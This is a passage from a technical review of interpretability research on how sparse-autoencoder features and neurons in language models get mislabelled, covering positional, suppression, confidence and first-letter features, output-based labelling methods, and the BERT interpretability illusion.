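The screen also works poorly for features that respond to a short, sharply bounded stretch of text. If a value is constant over the first fraction p of a context and zero afterwards, the size of ρ is √(3p(1 − p)). This is only 0.17 for the first ten tokens of 1,024, and it reaches 0.4 only if the stretch covers 58 tokens. The invented dateline feature would therefore fail the screen if its projections followed its values, although position completely determines when it fires. It also fires on too few tokens to be dense, so it would not be a candidate for the screen.

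### Paragraph breaks and line breaks

Sun and colleagues also added newlines to a text purely as formatting. Each added newline reset the distance used in the screen to zero, but the paragraph feature's projections continued as if the paragraph had not ended. The researchers conclude that the feature tracks real paragraph breaks and that distance from the last newline is only a proxy for this.

This matters when a screening result is turned into a test case. The suggested label, "distance from the last newline", would be accurate on most web text, where a newline usually ends a paragraph, but wrong on an old email or a court ruling with a fixed line width. If the test's author used the screening variable as the answer key, an explainer that correctly answered "position in the paragraph" would lose marks. The full stop is presumably also an imperfect proxy for the end of a sentence, since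 abbreviations and decimal numbers contain full stops.

Other features do restart at every line break. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width. To place a line break correctly, the model has to count the characters in the current line, compare that count with the width of earlier lines and check whether the next word will fit. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) adds causal evidence from a similar task. Removing three directions that carry the character count at layer 5 made the model's line breaks much less accurate at every width tested. This shows that the model uses the count, though it does not isolate the role of any single SAE feature.

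T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for single features of this kind in open models. The team wrapped 1,000 web documents into 150-character lines and recorded, for each token, the number of characters since the last newline. They then averaged each SAE feature's value at each count and ranked the features by how much this average varied along the line. This ranking can find features whose values rise and then fall along the line, which rank correlation misses. For example, one feature in Llama 3.1 8B peaks near character 62, and one in Gemma 2 9B peaks near character 69. In each of the three models examined, the 20 highest-ranked features had peaks spread over almost the whole line.

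Adding newlines can distinguish a paragraph feature from a line-length feature, which are hard to tell apart on ordinary text. The paragraph feature's values should continue across an added newline, while the line-length feature's values should start again. The same passage with and without hard line breaks makes a simple pair of test inputs, because the words are identical.

Code and tables can also provide test cases. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested how Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models represent indentation, bracket depth, position in a table and the size of numbers. When the current token was enough to determine the quantity, they found features that each covered a small range of its values. Representations were more complicated or incoherent when the quantity depended on information from several places in the text or on the text's meaning.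 A feature for one level of indentation would be a promising test case if most of its top examples came from database code, because a reader could easily mistake it for a feature for database code. Features for list markers and for the special tokens that separate turns in a chat are also worth looking for, since a program can locate both exactly.

### Published labels that name a topic

At least one of the position features has a published label that describes a topic. Neuronpedia, a public website that displays SAE features and their labels, describes feature 4341 in layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B as "scientific terminology related to statistics and data analysis". GPT-4o mini wrote the label from examples in OpenAI's format of tokens and values. Sun and colleagues describe feature 4341 in layer 5 as firing consistently at the beginnings of sentences. This is very probably the same feature, because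 the layer, SAE size and feature number all match, and Sun and colleagues took their firing frequencies from Neuronpedia.

The feature fires on more than 10% of tokens, which is enough to show that the label is far too narrow. A label's recall is at most the share of all tokens it covers divided by the share on which the feature fires. Even if statistical terms made up 1% of the text, which seems generous, the label's recall would be below 10%. The same calculation could flag other suspicious labels without running the model, given only a firing rate and a rough guess at how common the labelled topic is.

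This is less clearly a fully counterintuitive case. To count as one, the label would also have to fit the top examples, and GPT-4o mini may simply have misread them. Sun and colleagues note that the feature has strong values on topic sentences, which introduce what a paragraph is about. If many of the strongest examples came from scientific abstracts, a label naming a topic would be an understandable mistake, but someone would have to read the examples to find out.

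T-Tech reports a similar pattern for the line-length features. When it compared their values along the line with their automatic labels, the labels often sounded plausible but missed the role of position. It doesn't say how many labels had this problem. All its text also had artificial line breaks, so some of these features may respond to a topic as well when the text has no fixed width. Still, the pattern appeared across several models, which suggests that feature 4341 is not an isolated case.

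There is no good estimate of how many features track layout. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) tested 1,000 randomly chosen features from an SAE trained on single tokens of Qwen3.5-9B. A feature passed if at least six of ten passages on which it fired strongly shared a stable meaning or function, and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, was enough to explain them. Only 17.2% passed, but the rest are not all layout features, because features with no discernible pattern fail too. Because the test uses strong examples, it might also pass a layout feature, such as one that fires at the start of sentences, if its strongest examples all came from scientific papers.

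### Positional neurons

Researchers found single neurons that track position before they looked for SAE features that do the same. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. While counting neurons that never fired, they noticed some that fired only on the first few tokens of a text, whatever the text was.

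They then measured how much a token's position reveals about whether a neuron fires. Let f_p be the share of texts in which the neuron fires at position p, f its overall firing rate and T the number of positions, here 2,048. The mutual information is

I = (1/T) Σ_p [ f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

The mutual information between position and firing is zero if the firing rate is the same everywhere. The rate doesn't have to rise or fall steadily, so a neuron whose rate rises and then falls can score well. Voita and colleagues kept neurons that scored above 0.05. A neuron that fired on exactly the first ten positions would score only about 0.03 nats, because it is silent almost everywhere and knowing the position removes little uncertainty about whether it fires. Like the rank-correlation screen, this one would miss the dateline feature.

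Voita and colleagues computed how often neurons fired at each position in Wikipedia text, mathematics problems and computer code. If a neuron shows the same pattern in all three, the topic of the text is unlikely to explain its firing. Some neurons fired only before or after a certain position. Others switched on and off at regular intervals. Ten of these, in the second layer of the smallest model, together covered all 2,048 positions, and all ten were needed.

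OPT adds a learned vector for each absolute position to the input, which might limit how far findings about these neurons apply to newer models. GPT-2 does the same, and Chughtai and Lau, in *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, found positional features in GPT-2 small at the point where the model has only added the token and position vectors. Those features could simply be copies of the position vectors. Llama and Gemma build relative distance into the attention calculation instead, so their input has no position vectors to copy.

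Voita and colleagues addressed part of this worry by training two 125-million-parameter models, one with position vectors and one without. The model without them still developed many strongly positional neurons, but none that switch on and off at intervals. These periodic neurons also appeared only after long training, and the larger OPT models lacked them despite having position vectors. The exact position counters are therefore probably peculiar to small models with absolute positions, while neurons that distinguish early from late tokens are more general.

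More recent data support this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports linear regressions that predict the logarithm of a token's position from the middle-layer activations of eight models. On held-out articles, the regressions explained at least 91% of the variance in every model, though only GPT-2 uses learned position vectors. Because the regressions use all of the activations at once, they show that position is available in these models but not how many individual features track it.

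### The first token and harder negatives

Some features respond to a single position. Massive activations are unusually large values that appear in a few entries of a model's activity at a few tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, they occur mainly at the first token, a special marker that opens every text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes 62 Llama features that fire almost exclusively there. If a website displays the words that follow a firing token, the top examples for such a feature are document openings, and a reader could easily look for a common subject in them.

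These features would make awkward test cases, because only 3% of them reappeared when the SAE was retrained from a different random start. A test that includes one has to specify the exact SAE and how the text begins. With the opening marker present, a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in Llama's activity, but only 3% once the first token is left out. Without the marker, a single direction still accounts for 91% after the first token is left out, so large values must be appearing later in the text. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the figure stays at 99.7% even with the first token left out.

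The same work measured how label scores change when the silent passages in a test are harder, meaning that another feature with a similar direction fires on them. A second model read each label and rated how likely the feature was to fire on a passage. The score was the probability that a random firing passage received a higher rating than a random silent one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| 100 random features per model, average of eight models | Random silent passages | Harder silent passages |
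|---|---|---|
| Qwen writes the labels, Mistral rates the passages | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral writes the labels, Qwen rates the passages | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The researchers also scored the 100 most important features in each model and repeated everything with a modified SAE, which gave 64 averages. The harder passages lowered 63 of them. The exception was the average for the most important features of Qwen 2.5 7B, which rose from 0.59 to 0.63 when Mistral wrote the labels.

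When Qwen wrote the labels, the score for the most important Llama features fell only from 0.84 to 0.78, while the score for random Llama features fell from 0.82 to 0.68. First-token features may be part of the reason. Each passage consisted of the target token and up to 32 tokens before it, so a passage that ends at the first token has no earlier text and is easy to recognise. With the modified SAE, which leaves the dominant direction out of its training, the important features scored lower, at 0.74 and 0.60.

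The passage length creates a different problem for features that fire late in a document. A rater that sees only the 32 preceding tokens cannot distinguish token 200 from token 900, so it could not apply the label "late in the document" even if the label were correct, though it could apply a topic label to any passage.

### Checking the obvious reading

Even when a feature correlates highly with position, its top examples may not be misleading. If they are all first words of paragraphs on unrelated subjects, a careful reader may well find the right answer, which makes the feature closer to a matched control. A test author therefore also needs to have people or an explainer label the top examples without being told about the correlation. The feature is a useful candidate only if they agree on a reading other than position and that reading fits the examples.

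The correlation also doesn't prove that the feature tracks position. Because news reports often open with datelines, a feature that responded only to place names could also correlate with position. In that case, "place names" would be the correct label and "early tokens" the mistake, the reverse of the dateline example. Moving the text can distinguish these explanations, which adding more text of the same kind cannot do. For feature 4341, a tester could write sentences that begin with a statistical term and others that end with one, then do the same with cookery words. If the feature tracks sentence position, it should respond to "flour" at the start of a sentence and not to "variance" at the end. For a feature that tracks position in the whole document, it is enough to put a few hundred tokens of unrelated text before an unchanged passage.

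Existing tools can help detect wrong labels. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measures the purity of a label, which is high if the texts on which a feature fires strongly are the ones that contain the labelled concept. Low purity would be a useful warning that a topic label is wrong. The method rates natural texts from several levels of a feature's values, not just the highest. For one published set of Llama labels, the 10% with the best simulation scores had lower purity than the full sample.

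A test like this is less suitable for confirming a correct position label. Puri and colleagues assume that a concept is either present in a text or absent, and that it is absent from most texts. Nearly every passage contains the start of a sentence, so a correct sentence-start label would apply to almost all of them and could not separate passages that activate the feature strongly from those that activate it weakly. Detection, the common test of whether a feature fires anywhere in a passage, has the same weakness. Position labels need a test that scores each token separately and gives the simulator the passage's starting position in the document.

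## Features whose function shows only in the output

A position label describes only where a feature fires, so a tester can check it by running the feature on new text. Many labels also suggest what the feature does. A neuron that fires just before years, for example, might make the model less likely to predict them, though a reader will probably conclude that it helps. As with OpenAI's full-stop neuron, a tester can find out only by measuring the effect on the output.

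### From output weights to token scores

When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers, called its output weights, to the model's internal activity. The neuron's value determines how much of the list it adds. For an SAE feature, the feature's direction plays the same role. The unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the last layer's output into token scores and has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the output weights, w_out, gives the logit effect:

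logit effect = W_U w_out

An invented model has two numbers in its activity and four tokens in its vocabulary. One of its neurons has output weights (−2, 1). The row for "1984" is (3, 1), so the neuron's logit effect on that token is (3 × −2) + (1 × 1) = −5.

| Next token | Row of the unembedding matrix | Logit effect | Score without the neuron | Score when the neuron's value is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
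| "1984" | (3, 1) | −5 | 4 | 3.0 |
| "1991" | (3, 2) | −4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| "London" | (1, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| "March" | (1, 3) | 1 | 2 | 2.2 |

The model turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The neuron lowers the combined probability of the two years from 88% to 73%. A year is still the most likely next token, so anyone reading the text would see the neuron fire and the model then write a year.

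The calculation ignores the rescaling that models apply to their activity just before the unembedding, but for most features this only changes the size of the effect. It also ignores any effect a feature has through later layers, so it is most reliable for features near the end of the network.

### Suppression neurons

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) examined five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random initial weights. They looked at how each neuron's logit effects were distributed over the vocabulary, and three patterns stood out. A prediction neuron raises the scores of a small group of related tokens and barely changes the rest, while a suppression neuron lowers the scores of such a group. A partition neuron splits the vocabulary, raising the scores of one large group of tokens and lowering those of another.

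Two statistics pick out these patterns without running the model on any text. Let x be the neuron's effect on a token, which Gurnee and colleagues measured as the cosine similarity between the output weights and the token's row. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of x over the vocabulary. Then

skew = E[(x − μ)³] / σ³  and  kurtosis = E[(x − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution, is high when a few tokens have effects far from the average. The sign of the skew then shows whether the neuron promotes or suppresses those tokens. The figures below are for three invented neurons and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens.

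| Neuron | Effects | Kurtosis | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 on 20 tokens, 0 on the rest | 48 | +6.9 |
| Suppression | −1 on 20 tokens, 0 on the rest | 48 | −6.9 |
| Partition | +1 on 500 tokens, −1 on 500 tokens | 1 | 0 |

Partition neurons have low kurtosis, so they are identified by the high variance of their effects. The statistics also don't show what the affected tokens have in common, so Gurnee and colleagues ran automated tests of token properties, such as whether a token is a number in a given range. One suppression neuron lowers the logits of whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are nearly always years. Another lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.

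Suppression neurons are common in these models. Prediction neurons become more frequent from about the middle of the network, but suppression neurons far outnumber them at the very end. The pattern was much the same in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) also treats this pattern as the mark of a final stage of processing, in which the model sharpens a prediction it has already formed. All of these models are small and old, so the proportions may differ in current ones.

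Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is one that they suppress. For example, the neuron that lowers the probability of years tends to fire just before years. They hypothesize that it fires when a year is plausible but not certain. The model has several prediction and suppression neurons for the same kind of token, and together these may give a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them. The firing pattern is misleading even if this hypothesis is wrong.

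The obvious reading of a year-suppressing neuron, "predicts years", would correctly describe where the neuron fires but miss that it makes years less likely. Neurons in the same models that make years more likely can serve as matched controls, because their top examples could be very similar. The firing rates show how easy the mistake would be, but not how often explainers make it.

### Neurons that push against their own trigger

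A neuron can also suppress the token it has just read. Voita and colleagues searched OPT models for neurons that detect a single word. A neuron qualified if one to five tokens, usually variants of the same word, accounted for at least 95% of its firing, and if it fired at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 of these token detectors.

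Over 80% of the detectors lowered the score of the token that triggered them. One neuron in layer 10 fires on "school" and its variants. It raises the scores of "girl", "boy" and "district", and lowers those of "school", "School" and "schools" the most. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model is removing the identity of the current token, which it no longer needs in that form, while adding candidates for the next one.

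"The word school" describes well where this neuron fires. It misleads only someone who takes it to mean that the neuron strengthens the idea of a school, and so turns the neuron up to make the model write about schools. Even then, the logit effect doesn't settle what the model will write. Voita and colleagues found the detectors in the first half of the network, so dozens of later layers can still change the result.

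A tester also cannot assume that early neurons generally remove what they detect. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the direction each neuron detects with the direction it writes, in 12 models from families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. A cosine similarity near 1 means that the neuron adds more of what it detected, and one near −1 means that it removes what it detected. In all 12 models, the median similarity was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. This conflicts with the OPT result less than it seems to, because token detectors are a small and specially selected group, but a tester still needs to check the sign for each neuron.

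Neurons in the newer models are gated, so a neuron's value is the product of two separate readings of the activity. If the readings have opposite signs, the value can be strongly negative, and the neuron then subtracts its output weights instead of adding them. The same neuron can therefore make a word more likely in one context and less likely in another. Top examples contain only the highest values, so they leave out the contexts where the value is negative.

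### Features that change the model's confidence

Some features have almost no logit effect on any token but still change the output a great deal. They work through the rescaling step before the unembedding, which divides the activity by a measure of its overall size. Suppose the part of the activity that affects token scores has length 3, and a feature adds 4 units at right angles to it, in a direction that affects no scores. The total length rises from 3 to 5 (since 3² + 4² = 5²), so after rescaling, every score is three-fifths of what it would have been. A 3-point gap between two tokens shrinks to 1.8 points. If those are the only two tokens, the probability of the leading one falls from 95% to 86%. The ranking of the tokens is unchanged, but the model is less confident.

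Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron of this kind in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. Its output weights were among the largest in the model, yet its logit effects varied less than those of any other neuron. When they fixed its value at higher levels, the model's entropy rose. Entropy is −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens, and is high when the model spreads its probability widely. In some cases, though, raising the neuron's value lowered the entropy, so the full mechanism may be more complicated.

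Sun and colleagues looked for SAE features with the same role among the dense features of Gemma 2 2B. A standard matrix decomposition gives the directions in which the unembedding matrix has the least effect on token scores. These form an approximate null space, meaning a set of directions that the matrix nearly ignores. If u₁ to u_k are the k weakest directions and w is the list of weights that determines when a feature fires, the feature's alignment with the null space is the share of w's length that lies within it:

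α_k = √(Σ (u_j · w)²) / ‖w‖

In the layer 25 SAE, 99.6% of features had an α₁₀ below 0.2. Sun and colleagues called the rest null-space-aligned. Three-quarters of these were dense, and they made up 40% of the SAE's dense features. The 0.2 cutoff is not very strict, because a feature can reach it with only 4% of its squared length in the null space. For comparison, a random direction in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activations would score about √(10/2304) = 0.07.

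Alignment alone doesn't show that a feature controls confidence, so Sun and colleagues intervened:

1. They took the features with an α₁₀ above 0.3, using one from each pair with opposite directions.
2. They replaced the activity along each feature's direction with a constant, which removes whatever information it carried.
3. They measured how much the entropy changed at each token, and compared this with the change for 50 random features.
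4. They repeated the test with the rescaling factor frozen at the value it had before the intervention.

Some of the features changed the entropy much more than the random ones did, and feature 14325 had by far the largest effect. Removing its direction made the model more confident. This effect shrank substantially with the rescaling frozen, whereas a feature that worked by raising or lowering particular tokens would have kept its effect. Some of the effect remained, so the feature probably does not work only through rescaling. On ordinary text, the combined value of 14325 and its opposite, 13748, closely followed the entropy of the model's output.

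Sun and colleagues found the firing patterns of these features hard to interpret, and the tokens with the highest logit effects were mostly ones the model had rarely seen in training, so neither of these usual kinds of evidence helps an explainer. Any topic it named would probably be wrong. A correct label would read something like "fires when the model is unsure of the next token, and makes it less sure", and a tester could check both halves. This label would not suit every aligned feature, since some had a negligible effect on entropy.

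### First-letter features

Another group of features in the same model affects tokens based on their first letters. For each feature, Sun and colleagues listed the 100 tokens it raised most and the 100 it lowered most. They kept the feature if at least 90 tokens in either list started with the same letter. In layer 25 they found 114 such features, of which 21 were dense. Feature 15287 has 98 tokens that start with R in one of its lists. Others are narrower, such as feature 357, which affects tokens that start with "br".

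These features concern the first letter of the next token, which a reader of the top examples may not think to check. If most of the strongest examples for the "br" feature happened to come just before "Brazil" or "British", the reader would naturally guess that the feature is about geography. Inputs that separate the two explanations would be easy to write, since a first-letter feature should activate just before "bread" but not just before "France".

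This assumes that the feature fires where its letters are likely to come next. The search doesn't establish that, because it uses only the weights. The "br" feature fires on 0.6% of tokens, which is compatible with the assumption. The R feature fires on 16%, far more often than English words start with R. Its effect on the output is clear, but its firing rule must be broader than "before words that start with R", so an author would have to work out that rule before using the feature as a test case.

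### Writing labels from the output

Logit effects take little computation, so an explainer can receive them as evidence. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature whose top examples concern bidding and competition, while the tokens it raises most are forms of "war". Both descriptions are accurate, and together they suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "bidding war" and "culture war".

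They compared three kinds of evidence, with GPT-4o mini as the explainer in most cases:

- **Top examples**, in the usual way.
- **VocabProj**, which lists the 50 tokens with the highest logit effects and the 50 with the lowest.
- **TokenChange**, which turns the feature up while the model reads 32 short random texts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. Unlike VocabProj, this includes effects through later layers.

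They also combined all three, either by giving the explainer all the evidence at once or by joining the three finished labels.

The researchers then tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a second model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average value was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers generated text from open-ended prompts such as "I think that" while holding the feature at a fixed value, and did the same with two random features. A judge read the label and the three sets of text and chose the set that matched the label, so guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

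| Evidence for the label (% of labels that passed the input / output test) | Gemma 2 2B, SAE on the main activity | Gemma 2 2B, SAE on MLP layers | Llama 3.1 8B, SAE on the main activity | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 57 / 49 | 50 / 35 | 30 / 72 | 86 / 37 |
| VocabProj | 50 / 57 | 21 / 37 | 18 / 64 | 71 / 46 |
| TokenChange | 45 / 55 | 22 / 40 | 21 / 72 | 74 / 44 |
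| All evidence at once | 67 / 65 | 56 / 49 | 36 / 71 | 86 / 42 |
| Three labels joined | 58 / 67 | 32 / 50 | 29 / 75 | 85 / 45 |

(MLP layers are the parts of the network that contain the neurons.)

Among the three single methods, labels from top examples did best on the input test and usually worst on the output test, where they barely beat guessing in two of the four columns. On Llama's main activity, however, they matched the output better than VocabProj labels did. Combining the evidence helped most on Gemma's main activity, where both scores rose by about ten points over the best single method. But for the Llama neurons, VocabProj alone matched the output slightly better than either combination.

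The input scores are not comparable between columns. An SAE feature that does not activate on any of the ten sentences fails the test, whereas a neuron nearly always has some activation value, so even a random label for it could pass about half the time. This may partly explain why the neurons' scores are so high.

A revised version of *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) adds ratings from six graduate students, who showed the same overall preferences on 100 features. It also acknowledges that VocabProj and TokenChange can only describe what the vocabulary can express, which leaves out most position features, and that they do not distinguish raising a concept from lowering it.

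The missing sign is a serious problem for suppression neurons. The explainer receives the highest and lowest tokens as evidence about a single concept, so a neuron that lowers years and one that raises them could both receive the label "years". The output test might not catch this, because it holds the feature at both negative and positive values, so either neuron produces some text with more years in it. Output evidence can correct the topic of a label, but the explainer's input also has to show which tokens go up and which go down.

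A feature's effect on the output can also help researchers find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B that had never fired on a large text collection and so had no top examples. They wrote prompts from the tokens that each feature affected, and activated 62% of the residual stream features and 9% of the MLP features. Most of the successful prompts contained only the beginning-of-sequence token and one other token, so they show that these features can fire, but not what usually activates them.

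### Intervention scoring

The output test above asks a judge to choose between texts. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, use a graded score instead. A scorer model reads some text and assigns a probability to the label. The score is how much more probable the label becomes, on average, when the text comes from a model in which the feature has been changed:

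S = E[log p(label | text with the intervention)] − E[log p(label | ordinary text)]

If the average log probability is −18 with the intervention and −21 without it, S is 3, which makes the label about 20 times as likely (e³ ≈ 20). Almost any feature would score high under a strong enough intervention, because the intervention could force the model to repeat one word. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions of equal strength. They measure strength by how far an intervention moves the model's next-token probabilities from the original (the average KL divergence).

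One example is a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, but those places have no simple description. Its ordinary label scored 0.6 on detection, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A reader who saw only that score might conclude that the feature had no clear meaning.

Across many features in that layer, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with scores on fuzzing, the marked-words test that Chen examined. Features with poor input labels tended to have somewhat clearer effects. The comparison uses two labels for each feature, one written from its inputs and one from its effects, so it doesn't show that good input labels predict output badly. It does suggest that some features look meaningless only because researchers are describing their inputs rather than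 their effects.

### Which effect counts as the function?

A feature's function could reasonably mean the inputs that make it fire, its direct effect on the logits, or its total effect after later layers respond. Most published labels describe the inputs. For features like the reputation feature, Paulo and colleagues argue for describing the output, partly because that is simpler. The effect of such a feature may take only a few words to state, while predicting where it fires would require an explainer to reproduce much of the model's reasoning about what comes next. They also point out that anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour needs to know what the feature causes.

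*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature that fires strongly on tokens such as "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, which measures how well its inputs fit that description. Turning the feature up to high strength makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school", rather than write about anything primary. A different feature, with an output score of 0.81, steers the model's writing well. Summarizing that work in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) note that high input and output scores rarely occur in the same feature.

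The direct logit effect is easy to compute, but it can miss a feature's function entirely. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that reduce the output of attention heads. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens, weighting each by a share of attention, and the shares add up to 1. One neuron in layer 4 makes a head in layer 5 attend more to the first token of the text, which leaves less attention for the other tokens. The first token usually contributes very little, so the head's output shrinks, which the neuron's direct logit effect would not show.

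Total effects have a different problem, because they can change with the context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature from Gemma 2 2B in many different contexts, ran the remaining layers, and compared the resulting changes in token scores. The change at the feature's own layer always has the same direction. By the time it reached the output, it rarely did. They summarise the agreement between n contexts as the average cosine similarity between the changes v:

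C = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ_{i≠k} cos(v_i, v_k)

C is 1 if removing the feature always has the same effect. A low value is ambiguous. For example, if a feature pushes one way in two contexts and exactly the opposite way in two others, C is −1/3, even though all four effects lie on a single line. Hoang and colleagues therefore also test for such patterns.

Features linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, often had effects with some structure, though usually spread over several directions. Features that were active whenever the model followed a rule given in the prompt mostly had scattered effects. In one task, the prompt assigned an arbitrary answer to each of several word pairs, and the model had to find the pair and give its answer. Removing nine of these features together cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 94% on average.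 No list of promoted tokens could describe the nine features, because the right token was different in every prompt, so a good label would have to name the operation.

A feature's effects can also depend on how strongly someone intervenes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose top examples are disclaimers an AI system might give about itself. Without intervention, 88% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Adding a large amount of the feature did not make disclaimers more frequent. At medium strength, the model often replaced them with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at the highest strength they disappeared. The researchers conclude that the label describes when the feature is active, not what it causes.

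That conclusion may be too strong for this feature. The medium setting added to every token a vector about a third as large as the model's average activity on the prompts, and only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. A similar switch in Gemma 2 2B was cleaner. But when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen, they found no other coherent switches, which they attributed to the model's text breaking down at those strengths. Removing a feature where it is normally active, as Hoang and colleagues did, seems a better guide to what it does in ordinary use, though turning it up is the right test for someone who plans to steer with it.

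Graders can judge a label without choosing one of the three meanings, provided they mark each part of the label against the effect it describes. A label that is right about the inputs but leaves out the output is incomplete, but not wrong. The table applies this rule to the neuron that fires where a year is likely and lowers the scores of years.

| Label | Where the neuron fires | What it does to the output | Verdict |
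|---|---|---|---|
| "Fires where the next token is likely to be a year" | correct | not mentioned | incomplete |
| "Lowers the scores of years" | not mentioned | correct | incomplete |
| "Fires before years and helps to predict them" | correct | wrong | wrong |
| "Years" | unclear | unclear | too vague to mark |

Most automatic labels are closer to the last row. Given the label "years", a simulator would probably predict that the neuron fires on the years themselves, when it actually fires on the token before. A person might take the same label to mean that the neuron promotes years. Requiring the explainer to state the firing rule and the effect separately removes this ambiguity.

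## Testing a reading on text outside the top examples

To check a reading of where a feature fires, a tester needs text that differs usefully from the top examples. The easiest source is another text collection.

### Changing the text collection

BERT, a language model from 2018, turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each number in the last layer as a neuron and read the sentences on which it was highest. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others meant. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences described dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In a sample of online novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a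 briefcase. Each set suggests a clear but different label for the neuron.

The annotation study mentioned earlier tested how common this was. The researchers took the top ten sentences for each of 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions, and added 29 sets of ten randomly drawn sentences. Two annotators read each set without knowing which kind it was and looked for a property that at least three of the sentences shared.

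| Sets of ten sentences | Number | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

A single reader would have seen a pattern in about a third of the random sets (14% plus half of 38%). That rate is more relevant than the 14% to an explainer, which usually works as a single reader.

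Across four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. This average probably comes from very few neurons, because the counts for the separate collections add up to 25, which suggests that each of the "25 neurons" was one neuron in one collection. Two annotators could also name different patterns for the same ten sentences. The average is good evidence that readings change with the collection, but it doesn't reliably show how often they do.

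Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the illusion. A simple classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from using its 768 numbers, so each collection covers only its own region of what BERT can represent. Within a region, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction, even a random one, are likely to be close to each other and therefore similar. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest also filled 48% of the top-ten places across neurons, though the illusion persisted without them.

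Some meaning does carry over between collections. The researchers sorted sentences into fifths by a neuron's value and checked whether a common word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the fifths. In a single collection, chance would produce this for 1.7% of neuron–word pairs, but it happened for 23% to 30% of them. It happened in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs. That is far more than chance would produce in all four, but only about one in fourteen of the associations found in a single collection.

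Neuron 221 is not a counterintuitive case as defined here, because nobody has stated the rule it follows. It is also in BERT, an old model, and explainers now mostly label SAE features, which are meant to be cleaner. But *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the same illusion in SAE labels that are too broad, and reports that it becomes more severe as larger SAEs learn more specific features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns stay at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on a common test of interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones. Their features may still follow real patterns in the text, because parts of these SAEs were trained. Even so, the similar scores suggest that a high label score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's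 own features.

Taking the top examples from recipes instead of news would be enough to show that "place names" is the wrong label for the invented dateline feature. Few recipes open with a place name, so the top examples would mostly be ordinary words from the first ten tokens, tied at a value of 9. An explainer given both sets of examples would have good evidence against the label.

### Readings that hold within one document

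A feature's meaning can also stay consistent within a document but change from one document to the next. Sun and colleagues found such features among the dense features of Gemma 2 2B and called them context-binding.

Suppose a feature fires on passages about the buyer in a merger report and on passages about the away team in a football match report. If most of its top examples came from the merger report, the obvious reading would be "companies buying other companies". That label would also fit the rest of the merger report well. A tester who randomly split passages into examples and test items would put parts of the same document in both sets, and the wrong label would pass. Holding out whole documents avoids this, as does taking at most one top example from each document.

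A feature may therefore have a consistent function even if its subject changes from one document to the next. It might mark one of a document's main subjects so that the model can keep it apart from the others. This is still hard to turn into a test case, because the label "one of the main subjects" can't be used to predict the feature's values in a new document until someone can state what determines which subject it marks.

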